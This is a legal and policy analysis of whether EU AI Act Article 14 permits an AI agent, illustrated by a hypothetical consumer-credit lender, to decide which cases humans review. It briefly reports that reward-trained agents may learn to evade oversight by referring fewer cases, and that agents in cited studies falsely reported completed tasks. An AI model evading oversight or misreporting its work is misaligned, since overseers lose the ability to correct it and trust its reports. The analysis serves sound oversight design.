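# Whether human oversight laws permit an AI system to decide when it is overseen

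## Who or what can trigger human review of an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct and stop the system while it is in use. Several bodies of law require some form of it. The best known is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. Under Article 14, certain systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. Data protection law in the EU and the UK also restricts automated decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement. Both sets of rules are written on the assumption that people arrange the oversight and carry it out. Some systems, however, do part of the arranging themselves, because they complete most cases on their own and choose which ones a human will see.

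### Terms and roles

Article 3 of the Act originally defined 68 terms, but not human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and that requires one or more people to monitor the system and intervene where necessary. Its examples of intervention include correcting an output, halting a process and escalating a decision.

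Escalation is the referral of a case or action to a human before it takes effect. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, a person escalates after monitoring has revealed a risk. Software, however, may escalate before any person has noticed anything. The framework's closest equivalent to this is handover, where a human takes over because the system has failed or reached the limit of its competence. They rank handover as the least demanding way for oversight to reduce harm.

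The AI Act divides the duties for high-risk AI systems between providers and deployers. High-risk systems are those in the categories that the Act subjects to design and oversight requirements. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. The deployer assigns human oversight to a natural person, the overseer, who must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support under Article 26. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) similarly describes an overseer as someone systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene.

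An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, notes that there is no agreed definition and defines agents by their tools, which let them run code, call other programs and send messages. This matters for oversight because an agent may already have acted by the time a person sees its output, whereas older software would have produced a recommendation for someone to read.

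### A lender with 10,000 applications a month

A hypothetical lender (the deployer) buys an AI agent from a software company (the provider) to handle consumer credit applications. The agent reads each application, fetches the credit file, compares the stated income with bank records, decides, and sends the letter. Of 10,000 applications a month, the agent on its own approves 7,500 and refuses 2,000. It refers the remaining 500 to the lender's staff, who decide them. The 9,500 applications that the agent completes without any human looking at them are unreferred cases.

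The agent is a high-risk AI system because the Act lists evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons as a high-risk use. Sending some applications to staff does not change that. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the classification only on intended purpose, regardless of human involvement. The draft also treats several AI components that jointly influence an individual decision as a single system, and extends this to agents. A provider therefore could not take the referral function outside the rules by moving it into a separate module.

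*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the duties for the lender's category of system now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

### Six sources of a review

The law itself can trigger human review. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, Article 14 of the EU AI Act forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, whatever the software's confidence score. Some police and border uses are exempt from this requirement.

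The provider can design the system to require human review. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default requires the user to approve each action. The deployer can add reviews through its own settings, as when the lender has staff read every refusal during the agent's first month. An overseer can also start an unplanned review, as when a credit officer notices that refusals in one town have doubled and pulls the files.

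The affected person can also ask for a review. The European Parliament's summary of the EU's new consumer credit directive describes a right to human intervention from the creditor whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), the directive applies from 20 November 2026, a year before the AI Act's duties do. People will probably use this right mostly to challenge refusals. The lender's agent approves 7,500 applications a month, but someone who receives a loan they cannot afford has little reason to complain on the day they get it.

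Last, the system itself can start the review. For example, the agent finds that a payslip and a bank statement don't match, so it holds the application and passes it to staff. Self-triggered review is human review that happens because the AI system itself referred the case or action.

### Approval and supervision

In two older terms, a human "in the loop" approves each decision before it takes effect, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, but the system acts by default. Baum and Laux compare the approving human to a gate and the supervising human to a switch. A system that acts unless a human vetoes within a limited time has a switch, not a gate. An officer who clicks "approve" on everything is still a gate, since nothing goes out without the click, but Baum and Laux deny that such a person is an overseer.

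Anthropic interprets its data on Claude Code as showing that users shift from approving the agent's actions towards actively monitoring them as they gain experience. Newer users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

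Self-triggered review doesn't fit neatly into either "human in the loop" or "human on the loop". Baum and Laux define a process as having a human in the loop only if it can produce no decision without that human, and a human on the loop only if every case would by default run to completion without one. The lender's agent completes 9,500 applications without anyone's approval and holds 500 until someone acts. Baum and Laux handle mixed cases by dividing the process, as with a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but selects its own route. Divided this way, the lender's process has staff as gates for the referred applications and at most as switches for the rest. But the lender's agent may decide which part each application belongs to, while the car's division is the same on every journey.

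### Four kinds of escalation rule

Escalation rules determine which cases an AI system refers for human review, and they differ in how much of that decision they leave to the system.

An AI system has the least discretion when people write a fixed condition for review, such as "refer every application above €25,000", and the software only checks whether the condition holds. One could equally say that the provider or deployer who wrote the condition triggered the review, and for legal purposes that may be the better description.

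A score threshold leaves more to the machine. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a version with two cut-offs. In the lender's case, the model would estimate the probability p that each applicant will repay. The system would approve applications at or above the upper cut-off, refuse those below the lower one, and send the rest to staff. If the aim is to make as many correct decisions as possible, the value of reviewing an application is min(p, 1 − p), which is the chance that the machine's best guess is wrong. This is 0.5 for an application scored 0.5 and 0.03 for one scored 0.97. A lender that can pay for 500 reviews a month should therefore review the 500 applications with scores closest to 0.5.

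The result depends on two strong assumptions, that reviewers never err and that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 97 in 100 applicants with a score of 0.97 repay. If the scores are poorly calibrated, the model can be wrong about an application with high confidence, and the threshold then keeps that application from reaching staff. The calculation also starts from the lender's budget, so the figure of 500 may be far from the number of applications that need human review.

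A provider can instead train a separate referral model to choose who handles each case. Researchers call this learning to defer, and *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits its early development to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and to Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) sets out the training objective, which adds up the predictor's error on each case it keeps and a penalty for using the human expert on each case it hands over. Training looks for the division of cases that makes this total smallest. Because the penalty can vary with the case and the expert, the referral model may learn to leave a doubtful application with the predictor if staff do badly on similar applications. People choose the penalties and the training data, but nobody writes the rule that divides the cases.

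An AI system has the most discretion when the model making the decision also judges whether to trigger human review. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a narrow form of this, in which a model answers yes, no or "TBD", meaning that the evidence is insufficient. The training data include examples labelled TBD, so the model learns to refer cases, although a deployer can still add a threshold.

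An agent built on a general-purpose model has far more latitude, since it may stop at any step and for reasons that nobody listed. According to Anthropic, an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful, but one that always pushes on may misread what the user wanted. In Anthropic's usage study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that its stops track difficulty to some degree. The company cautions that the agent may still be stopping at the wrong moments. By the model's own classification, 35% of the stops offered the user a choice between approaches and only 11% sought approval or confirmation before an action, so an agent that often asks questions may still rarely ask for permission.

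### Why the kind of rule may matter in law

When the condition for review is fixed, a person has decided what humans will review, and the software carries out that decision. Anyone can read the condition, predict which applications it will catch and ask its author to justify it. Baum and Laux would count this as a form of human control they call anticipatory, provided that people set the boundaries for a live system and revise them based on how it behaves. Article 14 also expects the provider to identify the oversight measures before the system goes on the market. "Refer everything above €25,000" is plainly such a measure, but it is less clear that "the model will ask when it is unsure" is one, since the provider can measure that tendency but cannot say in advance which applications it will cover.

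The same error can also cause both a wrong decision and a failure to refer it for review. If the agent mistakes a forged payslip for a genuine one, it will probably approve the loan, and it will have no reason to refer the application. A condition based on the size of the loan still triggers review because it doesn't depend on the agent's assessment of the payslip.

Fixed conditions are not always the safer choice. The €25,000 rule sends a routine €26,000 loan to staff and lets a suspicious €4,000 loan through, while a model with some discretion might catch the suspicious one. In *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, the lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło accepts that a human may in some circumstances oversee only selected cases, and calls the rules for selecting them an "open question". Thresholds and referral models fall between fixed conditions and model discretion. People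 set the threshold or the training objective, but how much control this gives them depends on how good the model's scores are.

### Three separate powers

People who speak of a human "having the final say" tend to conflate three powers: choosing which cases get reviewed, deciding those cases, and stopping the system. Different people, or a person and a machine, can hold these powers separately. At the lender, the credit officers decide the 500 referred applications and can depart from anything the agent suggests, while the head of credit can switch the agent off. Neither power includes choosing which 500 applications reach the officers, and if the agent escalates cases on its own judgement, no person at the lender makes that choice.

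Article 14 lists the power to override an output and the power to halt the system, but it does not separately list the power to choose which cases people review. Both listed powers depend on that choice. An officer can overturn a refusal only after learning of it. The head of credit needs a reason to halt the system, and if people read only the applications the agent classed as difficult, a fault in the 9,500 it classed as easy may go unnoticed for months.

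## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires of the overseer and the system

Article 14 does not mention escalation, so whether a system may choose which cases people review depends on the article's general wording about what an overseer must be able to do.

### The wording, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 sets the basic design duty: the system must be designed so that natural persons can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company, so neither the lender's agent nor a second AI system that watches the agent can be the overseer. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) found the near-final text of early 2024 clearer on this point than the Commission's 2021 proposal, whose German version referred only to "Personen", a word that can include companies.

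Paragraph 1 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use. Testing before release may reduce the risk that oversight has to deal with, but it does not remove this requirement. According to Griesel and Matschak, an expert group that advised the Commission before the Act had thought that intensive testing could compensate for weak human supervision.

The purpose of oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. At the lender, the main risks are to rights, such as refusing people because of a characteristic that stands in for ethnic origin. An escalation rule that refers cases with doubtful scores may do little to prevent this. If the agent has learned to refuse residents of one district, it will probably refuse them with high confidence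 and refer few of them. The rule could then lower the lender's overall error rate without serving the purpose in paragraph 2.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system before sale, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Griesel and Matschak conclude that oversight demands should rise with the degree of automation, and that they start high because the article covers only high-risk systems. Parliament had wanted to write proportionality into paragraph 1, but the negotiators moved it to the later paragraphs. This suggests that the lender can adjust the form of its oversight to the risk but cannot settle for ineffective oversight.

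Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies and malfunctions. The Commission first proposed full understanding, which Parliament thought unrealistic for autonomous systems. For an agent that selects its own cases for review, the relevant limitations surely include the kinds of application it tends not to refer.
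- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as over-reliance on a system's output. An overseer of the lender's agent could also over-rely on the absence of a referral.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. An officer needs to know whether a referral means a missing document, a borderline score or a suspected forgery. The officer also needs to know how little a non-referral may mean.
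- (d) Decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or stop it in a safe state. The qualification about a safe state came late in the drafting, and Griesel and Matschak illustrate the need for it with a system monitoring a patient's vital signs during surgery, where a sudden shutdown could be fatal. At the lender, a safe state would mean that pending applications wait for staff and do not turn into refusals.

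*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a study of how EU legislation applies to agents, interprets the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" to mean that people need not intervene before every decision. Whether they must intervene depends on the risk that remains after other safeguards, as assessed in the provider's risk management process. On this reading, an agent may complete an action alone if the remaining risk is acceptable, but not if the action's irreversibility or effect on fundamental rights makes it unacceptable. Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which does not depend on this assessment.

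### What recital 73 adds

Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they cannot create duties on their own. Two passages in *Recital 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are relevant to review that an AI system triggers itself.

Recital 73 of the Act says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and responds to its human operator. A fixed condition can meet this description if separate software enforces it, as when a lender's payment system will not release a loan above €25,000 without an officer's approval. There is no comparable constraint if an AI agent uses its own judgement to decide which cases to refer to a human, because it overrides nothing when it decides not to refer one.

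Training can make this difference more serious. According to a report on multi-agent systems cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, reinforcement learning (training by reward) can produce strategies for evading oversight that the original model did not have. If the lender's provider rewards the agent for completing applications quickly, and each referral slows it down, the agent may learn to make fewer referrals, even if nobody intended this. A constraint enforced by separate software would still apply, whatever the agent had learned.

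The other passage says it is essential, "as appropriate", for high-risk systems to include mechanisms that guide and inform the overseer's decisions about "if, when and how to intervene". Both sides can cite this passage. An alert from the agent is a mechanism that informs the overseer, so the recital plainly provides for help from software. But the decision about whether and when to intervene belongs to a natural person. The officer makes that decision with the agent's help when the agent refers an application, but makes no decision about an unreferred application unless another source of information prompts one.

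### The argument that self-triggered review complies

The argument for compliance assumes that Article 14 requires overseers to be able to intervene but not to approve each case, that it allows oversight measures built into the system, and that alerts help overseers intervene. If all three assumptions hold, an agent that handles routine applications and refers the rest would seem to satisfy the article.

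The best-supported claim is that Article 14 requires overseers to be able to intervene. Paragraph 4 sets out what they must be "enabled" to do, and nothing in it obliges them to act in a given case. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of the penalties attached to failed oversight, likewise states that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system but not to be present. Griesel and Matschak also conclude that a person does not seem to need to validate an output before it takes effect. Paragraph 5 supports this reading, since its duty to verify each biometric identification would add little if paragraph 4 already required approval of every output.

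Baum and Laux reach a similar result from their causal definitions. They conclude that an overseer "can intervene without being involved in every individual decision", because an overseer stands outside the process and corrects it. Their philosophical account fits Article 14, but they use the Act as background and do not set out to interpret its terms.

Under Baum and Laux's definitions, the lender's credit officers are gates for the 500 applications referred each month, so deciding those applications is not oversight. One person can be both a gate and an overseer, but Baum and Laux warn that this invites conflicts of interest and automation bias, and they suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at patterns across cases. If the lender's staff only decided the applications the agent refers, the lender would have no overseer.

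Paragraph 3 and the article's history support the premise about built-in measures. Griesel and Matschak report that the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI counted certain design-stage limits as human oversight if they would make a system hand a decision over to a human. It also listed prior validation of outputs, later review and real-time monitoring. However, the White Paper was a policy paper, and in the handover it described, people had set the limits in advance.

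*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a general account. It addresses the problem that approving each of an agent's actions would remove the benefit of using an agent, while reviewing only totals and trends may reveal harm too late. Under its proposal, a person writes down the agent's rules, values and escalation conditions before it starts work. Escalation conditions may include uncertainty thresholds and automatic handovers. The agent then acts within these limits, and the person later reads its records and revises the limits. The paper's example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour and escalating those that need her attention.

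Baum and colleagues argue that this arrangement is compatible with Article 14(4). The overseer can inspect the agent's records, which supports the monitoring in point (a), and the agent states its instructions as reasons, which helps the overseer interpret its output under point (c). The overseer can also revise the instructions, and handovers are enforced from outside the model, which together support the powers in points (d) and (e). They offer no counterpart to point (b), on automation bias. They also limit their account to a single person supervising one or more agents, and say that extending it to cases where an institution is in charge, which include the lender's, would take further work.

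Their account supports self-triggered review only under certain conditions. They present advance instructions as a complement to intervention during use, not a replacement. They also acknowledge that documented instructions and inspection schedules can become "oversight theatre", which gives the appearance of control that nobody has. A provider who relied on this account would need to show not only that the agent asks when it is unsure, but also that someone sets the escalation conditions, reads the records of both referred and unreferred cases, and changes the conditions when they fail.

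The text of Article 14 imposes a similar limit. Paragraph 3 allows the provider to choose built-in measures alone, but paragraph 4 implements paragraph 3, so its requirements for the overseer's five abilities still apply. Referral can therefore be a lawful oversight measure, but it may not be sufficient on its own.

Alerts help overseers with the cases that produce them. With 500 files to read instead of 10,000, officers can give each one proper attention. But if referrals are the overseer's only source of information, a day without any may mean either that the agent met no problems or that it failed to recognise them. An agent's reports can also be false. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites work by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the underlying system showed otherwise. The premise that alerts help overseers therefore holds only when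 alerts add to other information rather than replace it.

### The argument that it does not comply

One premise of the opposing argument is that point (d) gives the overseer a power to use "in any particular situation", which the overseer seems unable to do for the 95% of the lender's applications that no overseer sees. The other is that the choice of when to intervene belongs to a natural person, whereas under self-triggered review the agent makes it.

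The claim about unseen cases goes too far if taken literally. If overseers could override only decisions they had seen, every system that acts by default would violate point (d), and Article 14 would require a person to look at every case. That reading is hard to reconcile with the word "enabled" or with the separate rule in paragraph 5. Point (d) also lets the overseer "reverse" an output, so some corrections may come after the system has acted.

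A narrower version is more convincing. It requires that the overseer be able to reach any case while a correction can still do some good, with enough information to judge it. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a discussion platform run by the Commission, interprets points (d) and (e) similarly. It argues that they call for examining whether meaningful intervention was possible in the particular situation, and that this depends on how the system is built as well as on what it logs. The post has no legal authority, but its reading gives effect to the words "particular situation" without equating oversight with approval.

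Some decisions can be corrected later than others. The lender can reverse a wrongful refusal the next day by writing to the applicant, although the applicant may already have lost the car they wanted to buy. A loan is harder to undo once the money has left the account. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists financial transactions among the irreversible actions for which later review may not be enough. It concludes that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system needs a way for people to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt before a high-impact action.

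The claim that a person must choose when to intervene is based on recital 73 and the history of point (d). Griesel and Matschak trace that point to the expert group's idea of a "human in command", who can decide when and how to use an AI system in any particular situation. The idea is about the decision to use the system, which people can make in advance or during a case. For example, the head of credit can choose not to use the agent for self-employed applicants by sending all their applications directly to staff. Setting a score threshold could be the same kind of choice.

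Article 14 therefore does not seem to require a person to select each case for review. The objection is much stronger when the agent uses only its own judgement to decide which cases to escalate and the overseer has no independent way to examine the others, because nobody at the lender has decided which situations are safe for the agent to handle alone.

Some legal commentators demand more than Baum and Laux do, or doubt that agents can comply with Article 14 at all. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a provider of a high-risk agent can meet the relevant requirements only with infrastructure that assigns every proposed action a precisely determined level of oversight and records who was notified, what that person decided and why. Its reason is that Article 14 requires effective oversight during use, not merely a design that would permit it. A human would not have to approve every action,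 since the assigned level may be review afterwards. But an agent that decides for itself when to refer a case to a human would be difficult to reconcile with the requirement to assign levels, because no one could determine in advance which level applied.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that Article 14(4) assumes a framework of control that is hard to establish for AI agents in practice, and that the Act places only minimal obligations on deployers to implement the oversight measures that providers specify. *AI Agents Under EU Law* also cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures they could not realistically have prevented. The head of credit would be in that position if the lender named them as overseer of 10,000 applications and showed them only 500.

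### The lender in three versions

Suppose first that referral is the lender's only oversight. Officers decide the 500 applications that the agent sends them, but they cannot open the other 9,500 or stop the agent. This arrangement fails on either argument, because even the case for compliance requires that someone can monitor, override and halt the system, and nobody can do so for 95% of applications. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" are unlikely to excuse the gap, since a stop control costs little and an unlawful refusal can do serious harm.

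Suppose that the head of credit also has a live view of the agent's work and a control that stops the agent. The control satisfies point (e) if pending applications wait safely for staff after the agent stops. Whether the head of credit can monitor the system under point (a) depends on what the view contains. Counts of refusals by district, age group and loan size would reveal some problems that the agent had not detected, while a display of the agent's confidence in its decisions would mostly repeat the agent's assessment of those decisions.

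Watching individual decisions would not solve the problem, because 9,500 applications over 22 eight-hour working days come to about 54 an hour, which leaves too little time to check payslips against bank records. The stop control lets the head of credit halt all lending but not correct one refusal. Article 14 lists overriding an output and stopping the system as separate abilities, so one should not be able to substitute for the other. The lender could improve its case by arguing that stopping the agent for a single district or product amounts to deciding not to use it in a particular situation, but the head of credit would still have no way to correct a single decision they knew to be wrong.

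In a third version, the head of credit keeps the live view and the stop control, and can also open any application, read the full file and change the outcome. In principle, this covers all five abilities if the provider also supplies the information and guidance needed for points (a) to (c). The agent still refers cases, but people can also see the ones it does not refer.

The timing of the review would make a large difference. Baum and Laux say a review can correct an individual decision if it happens before the decision takes effect, even when it is done in batches. If the lender released letters and payments at the end of each day, the head of credit could pull an application that afternoon and change the outcome before it reached the applicant. A weekly check of completed files would mainly affect how the agent treats later applicants.

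This kind of delay does not have to stop the agent from working. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends suspending only the steps that depend on a held action, letting the others continue, and checking the dependent steps again before they run. For example, the agent could keep collecting documents for an application while the payment is on hold.

In the third version, the head of credit can open any of the 9,500 files, but may never do so without a reason to choose a particular one. Complaints, statistics and random selection could all supply reasons that do not come from the agent. Without any such source, the head of credit would have every formal power in paragraph 4, but it would be doubtful whether the oversight was effective under paragraph 1.

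That doubt would be hard to settle in an inspection. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of testing. In the first, an auditor with a checklist would ask whether there is a stop button and whether staff have had training. The third version would probably pass. In the second, an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed and corrected faulty outputs. The lender might fail such a test if most of the faults were in cases the system had not referred to them. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept explanations a company constructs afterwards.

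### Two people for every biometric match

Paragraph 5 requires two people to separately confirm every remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it, so the system cannot select which matches people review. A system that referred only its doubtful matches to people, and let a security company act on the rest, would violate this rule however accurate it was. Adding a live view or a stop control would not make the system compliant, because the paragraph requires the checks in addition to the other measures.

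Recital 73 makes the two-person check easier to carry out but does not remove it. The two people may come from different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The recital also says that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatic entries in the system's logs may be enough to record the separate checks. Software can therefore document the reviews and assign them to the right people, but it cannot decide that a match needs no review.

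The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, and it applies only where the two-person requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The rest of Article 14 still applies, so an exempt police force must be able to monitor, override and stop its system. The arguments about the lender would also apply to whether the force could let the software choose which matches an officer reviews, but the person identified would have more at stake.

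Even where no exception applies, the rule protects people only against action on an unverified match. When the software fails to recognise a face, there is no identification to verify, so the software still determines which faces come to human attention.

### Application dates, guidance and court cases

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for the lender's agent to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for all stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI systems embedded in products that EU product safety law already regulates.

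Article 111(2), whose scope the amending regulation clarified, also provides a grace period. It broadly exempts systems that were on the market before the duties began to apply, until their design changes significantly. A provider that starts selling its agent in early 2027 might therefore be exempt from Article 14 for some time after December 2027.

There is still little official guidance on what Article 14 requires. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk, and state that further guidelines on the requirements for such systems will follow "in the future". As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published them. They would not bind the courts, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has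 issued a guideline on human oversight under Article 14, but it is national guidance and not a ruling.

Technical standards could give providers more certainty, because the Act presumes that a system complies if it meets a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, they had by then published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The unfinished standards include the one that *AI Agents Under EU Law* identifies as covering Article 14.

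No court or authority appears to have ruled on whether self-triggered review satisfies Article 14. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identifies two cases at the Court of Justice as the first to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. Both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. In one, a Bulgarian court asks about a mobile phone company's automatically generated invoices, including whether a judge may review such decisions, but none of its 17 questions concerns Article 14 (*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, Official Journal, 2025). The other, C-245/25, includes a question about whether national courts may ask the Court of Justice to interpret provisions that are in force but do not yet apply (EU Law Radar). If they may not, they could not ask it about the lender's duties under Article 14 until December 2027.

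## Who answers for the escalation rule

The EU AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, which may be individuals, companies or public bodies. It gives no duties to AI systems. If the lender's agent approves a loan based on a forged payslip without referring the application, the provider, the lender or both may have breached the Act. Who is responsible depends largely on who set the escalation rule, what each of them knew about it and whether either could have changed it.

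### Performing a duty through software

Providers and deployers may use software to perform their duties. For example, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but the provider remains responsible for its record-keeping duty.

Escalation is harder to treat this way because it involves a judgement about risk. Under Article 9, the provider must identify its system's risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Each time the lender's agent completes an application alone, it in effect treats that application as safe enough to skip human review. The provider can leave this judgement to the agent only if someone there has already decided, based on evidence, that the agent makes it well enough.

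On this reading, a provider can use the model to meet its duty if people chose the escalation rule, tested how it behaves and can still change it. The provider abandons its duty if nobody can say which kinds of case the model tends to decide without referring them to a person, or if the only evidence that it refers the right cases comes from the model itself.

This may look stricter than how companies treat employees, since a lender lets its credit officers decide when to consult a manager, usually without testing how well they do it. The difference is that the lender can appoint a credit officer as an overseer because the officer is a natural person, and it cannot appoint an agent. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisory agency, likewise places final responsibility for a system's actions on people at the provider and the deployer. Its guide to Article 14 adds that control cannot be transferred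 entirely to an AI system.

### What the provider must settle before sale

Article 16, in the amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the provider to ensure that the system meets the Act's technical requirements and to demonstrate this when an authority asks. For the escalation rule, the provider starts with risk management. The rule reduces some risks by sending cases to people, but it creates the risk of sending the wrong ones. The provider therefore needs to know what kinds of application the agent keeps when it should refer them, and how often. If the rule is a fixed condition, the provider can learn part of this by reading it. If the agent uses its own judgement, the provider has to test the agent on applications with known faults.

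Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. It does not mention the accuracy of referrals, but a single figure for the agent's decisions would leave out much of what a lender needs. If the agent decides 98% of the 9,500 unreferred applications correctly, it still gets 190 a month wrong, and the figure does not show whether those errors fall mainly on one group. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the technical documentation must include degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups. The provider could sensibly break down referrals in the same way. A lender could then see, for example, that the agent refers doubtful applications from salaried people but decides those from self-employed people itself.

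The logs need to cover decisions not to refer. AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed or took and the action a person finally took. An application that was never referred has only the first entry. To find out why nobody saw the case, an investigator would also need the score, the threshold and the version of the agent at that moment.

The European Commission's *Article 13* page shows that the instructions for use must describe the human oversight measures and any changes to the system that the provider determined in advance. The lender's duties refer to these instructions, so a gap in the instructions can lead to a gap in the lender's oversight.

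Before selling the system, the provider must also put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, the provider does this check itself, so no outside body has to examine the escalation rule before the agent starts deciding applications. After the sale, the provider must take corrective action if the system does not comply, so the provider needs a way to change the rule in agents that lenders already use.

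### What the lender must know and control

Article 26 requires the lender to follow the instructions, appoint suitable overseers, monitor the agent and keep its logs. To do this, the lender needs to know what triggers a referral, what the agent is likely to miss, and how many referrals its staff can handle properly.

An overseer needs authority over more than the 500 referred files. Suppose the head of credit learns that the agent is missing forged payslips but cannot change the threshold, send all such applications to staff or switch the agent off. The lender has assigned oversight to someone who lacks the authority to carry it out. The head of credit probably does not need to be able to rewrite the rule personally. A contractual right to have the provider change it, with the power to stop the agent in the meantime, might be enough.

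The lender must monitor the agent "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions require the lender to track only the number of referrals and how quickly staff handle them, the lender could follow them exactly without ever looking at an unreferred case. Article 26 also imposes a duty beyond the instructions. If the lender has reason to think that the agent may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. A lender that looks only at referred cases is unlikely to discover such a reason.

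Article 26 treats a financial institution as having met the monitoring duty if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. Whether anyone at a bank has to check unreferred cases may therefore depend partly on banking rules. The bank must still appoint competent overseers and follow the instructions.

Article 26 also sets a general minimum of six months for keeping logs that the deployer controls. Six months is short for consumer credit, since a borrower who should never have received a loan may not miss a payment until the second year. Financial institutions keep the logs with their other regulatory documentation, which may be kept longer. A lender not covered by the rules for financial institutions would do well to keep the logs for the life of the loan, as far as data protection law allows.

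The lender must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the agent. Article 27 requires this of deployers of credit-scoring systems, including private deployers. The lender must describe how it will implement human oversight, which groups the agent is likely to affect and what it will do if the risks materialise. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment if anything it described changes. A lender that halves its referrals would probably need to update its description of oversight.

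### Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism of the split

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's division of responsibility does not match the causes of automation bias. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. But psychological research links the bias to workload, training, accountability and the working environment, as well as system design. The provider controls the design and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the other causes.

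They propose reading Article 26 together with Article 14, so that a deployer must also enable awareness to the extent that it controls the causes. They call this reading plausible, but no court has yet confirmed it. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat their own duty as only a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. They consider this insufficient because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

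Escalation has a similar problem because the provider's rule may determine how many applications the agent refers, while the lender decides how many officers will read them. If the agent refers 500 applications and the lender has staff for 200 careful reviews, officers will hurry. If the lender asks the provider to reduce referrals to 200, officers will have time for each file, but no officer will see the other 300. Both companies have contributed to either result, and each can blame the other.

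A breach would also be hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision rarely shows that someone over-relied on a machine. They expect courts to depend on experts, who could check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. When an overseer relies too much on the absence of a referral, there may be no time stamp to check, because nobody opened the file.

Even with good records, people may disagree about what the right outcome was. In one of the paper's examples, a provider of hiring software treats selection as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system selects 30% of women and 40% of men, a ratio of 75%, which is below the provider's threshold. An overseer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law may apply a different test from the provider's. An escalation rule built on the 80% figure could therefore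 refer cases that the law permits and miss cases that it forbids.

### A threshold fixed before sale

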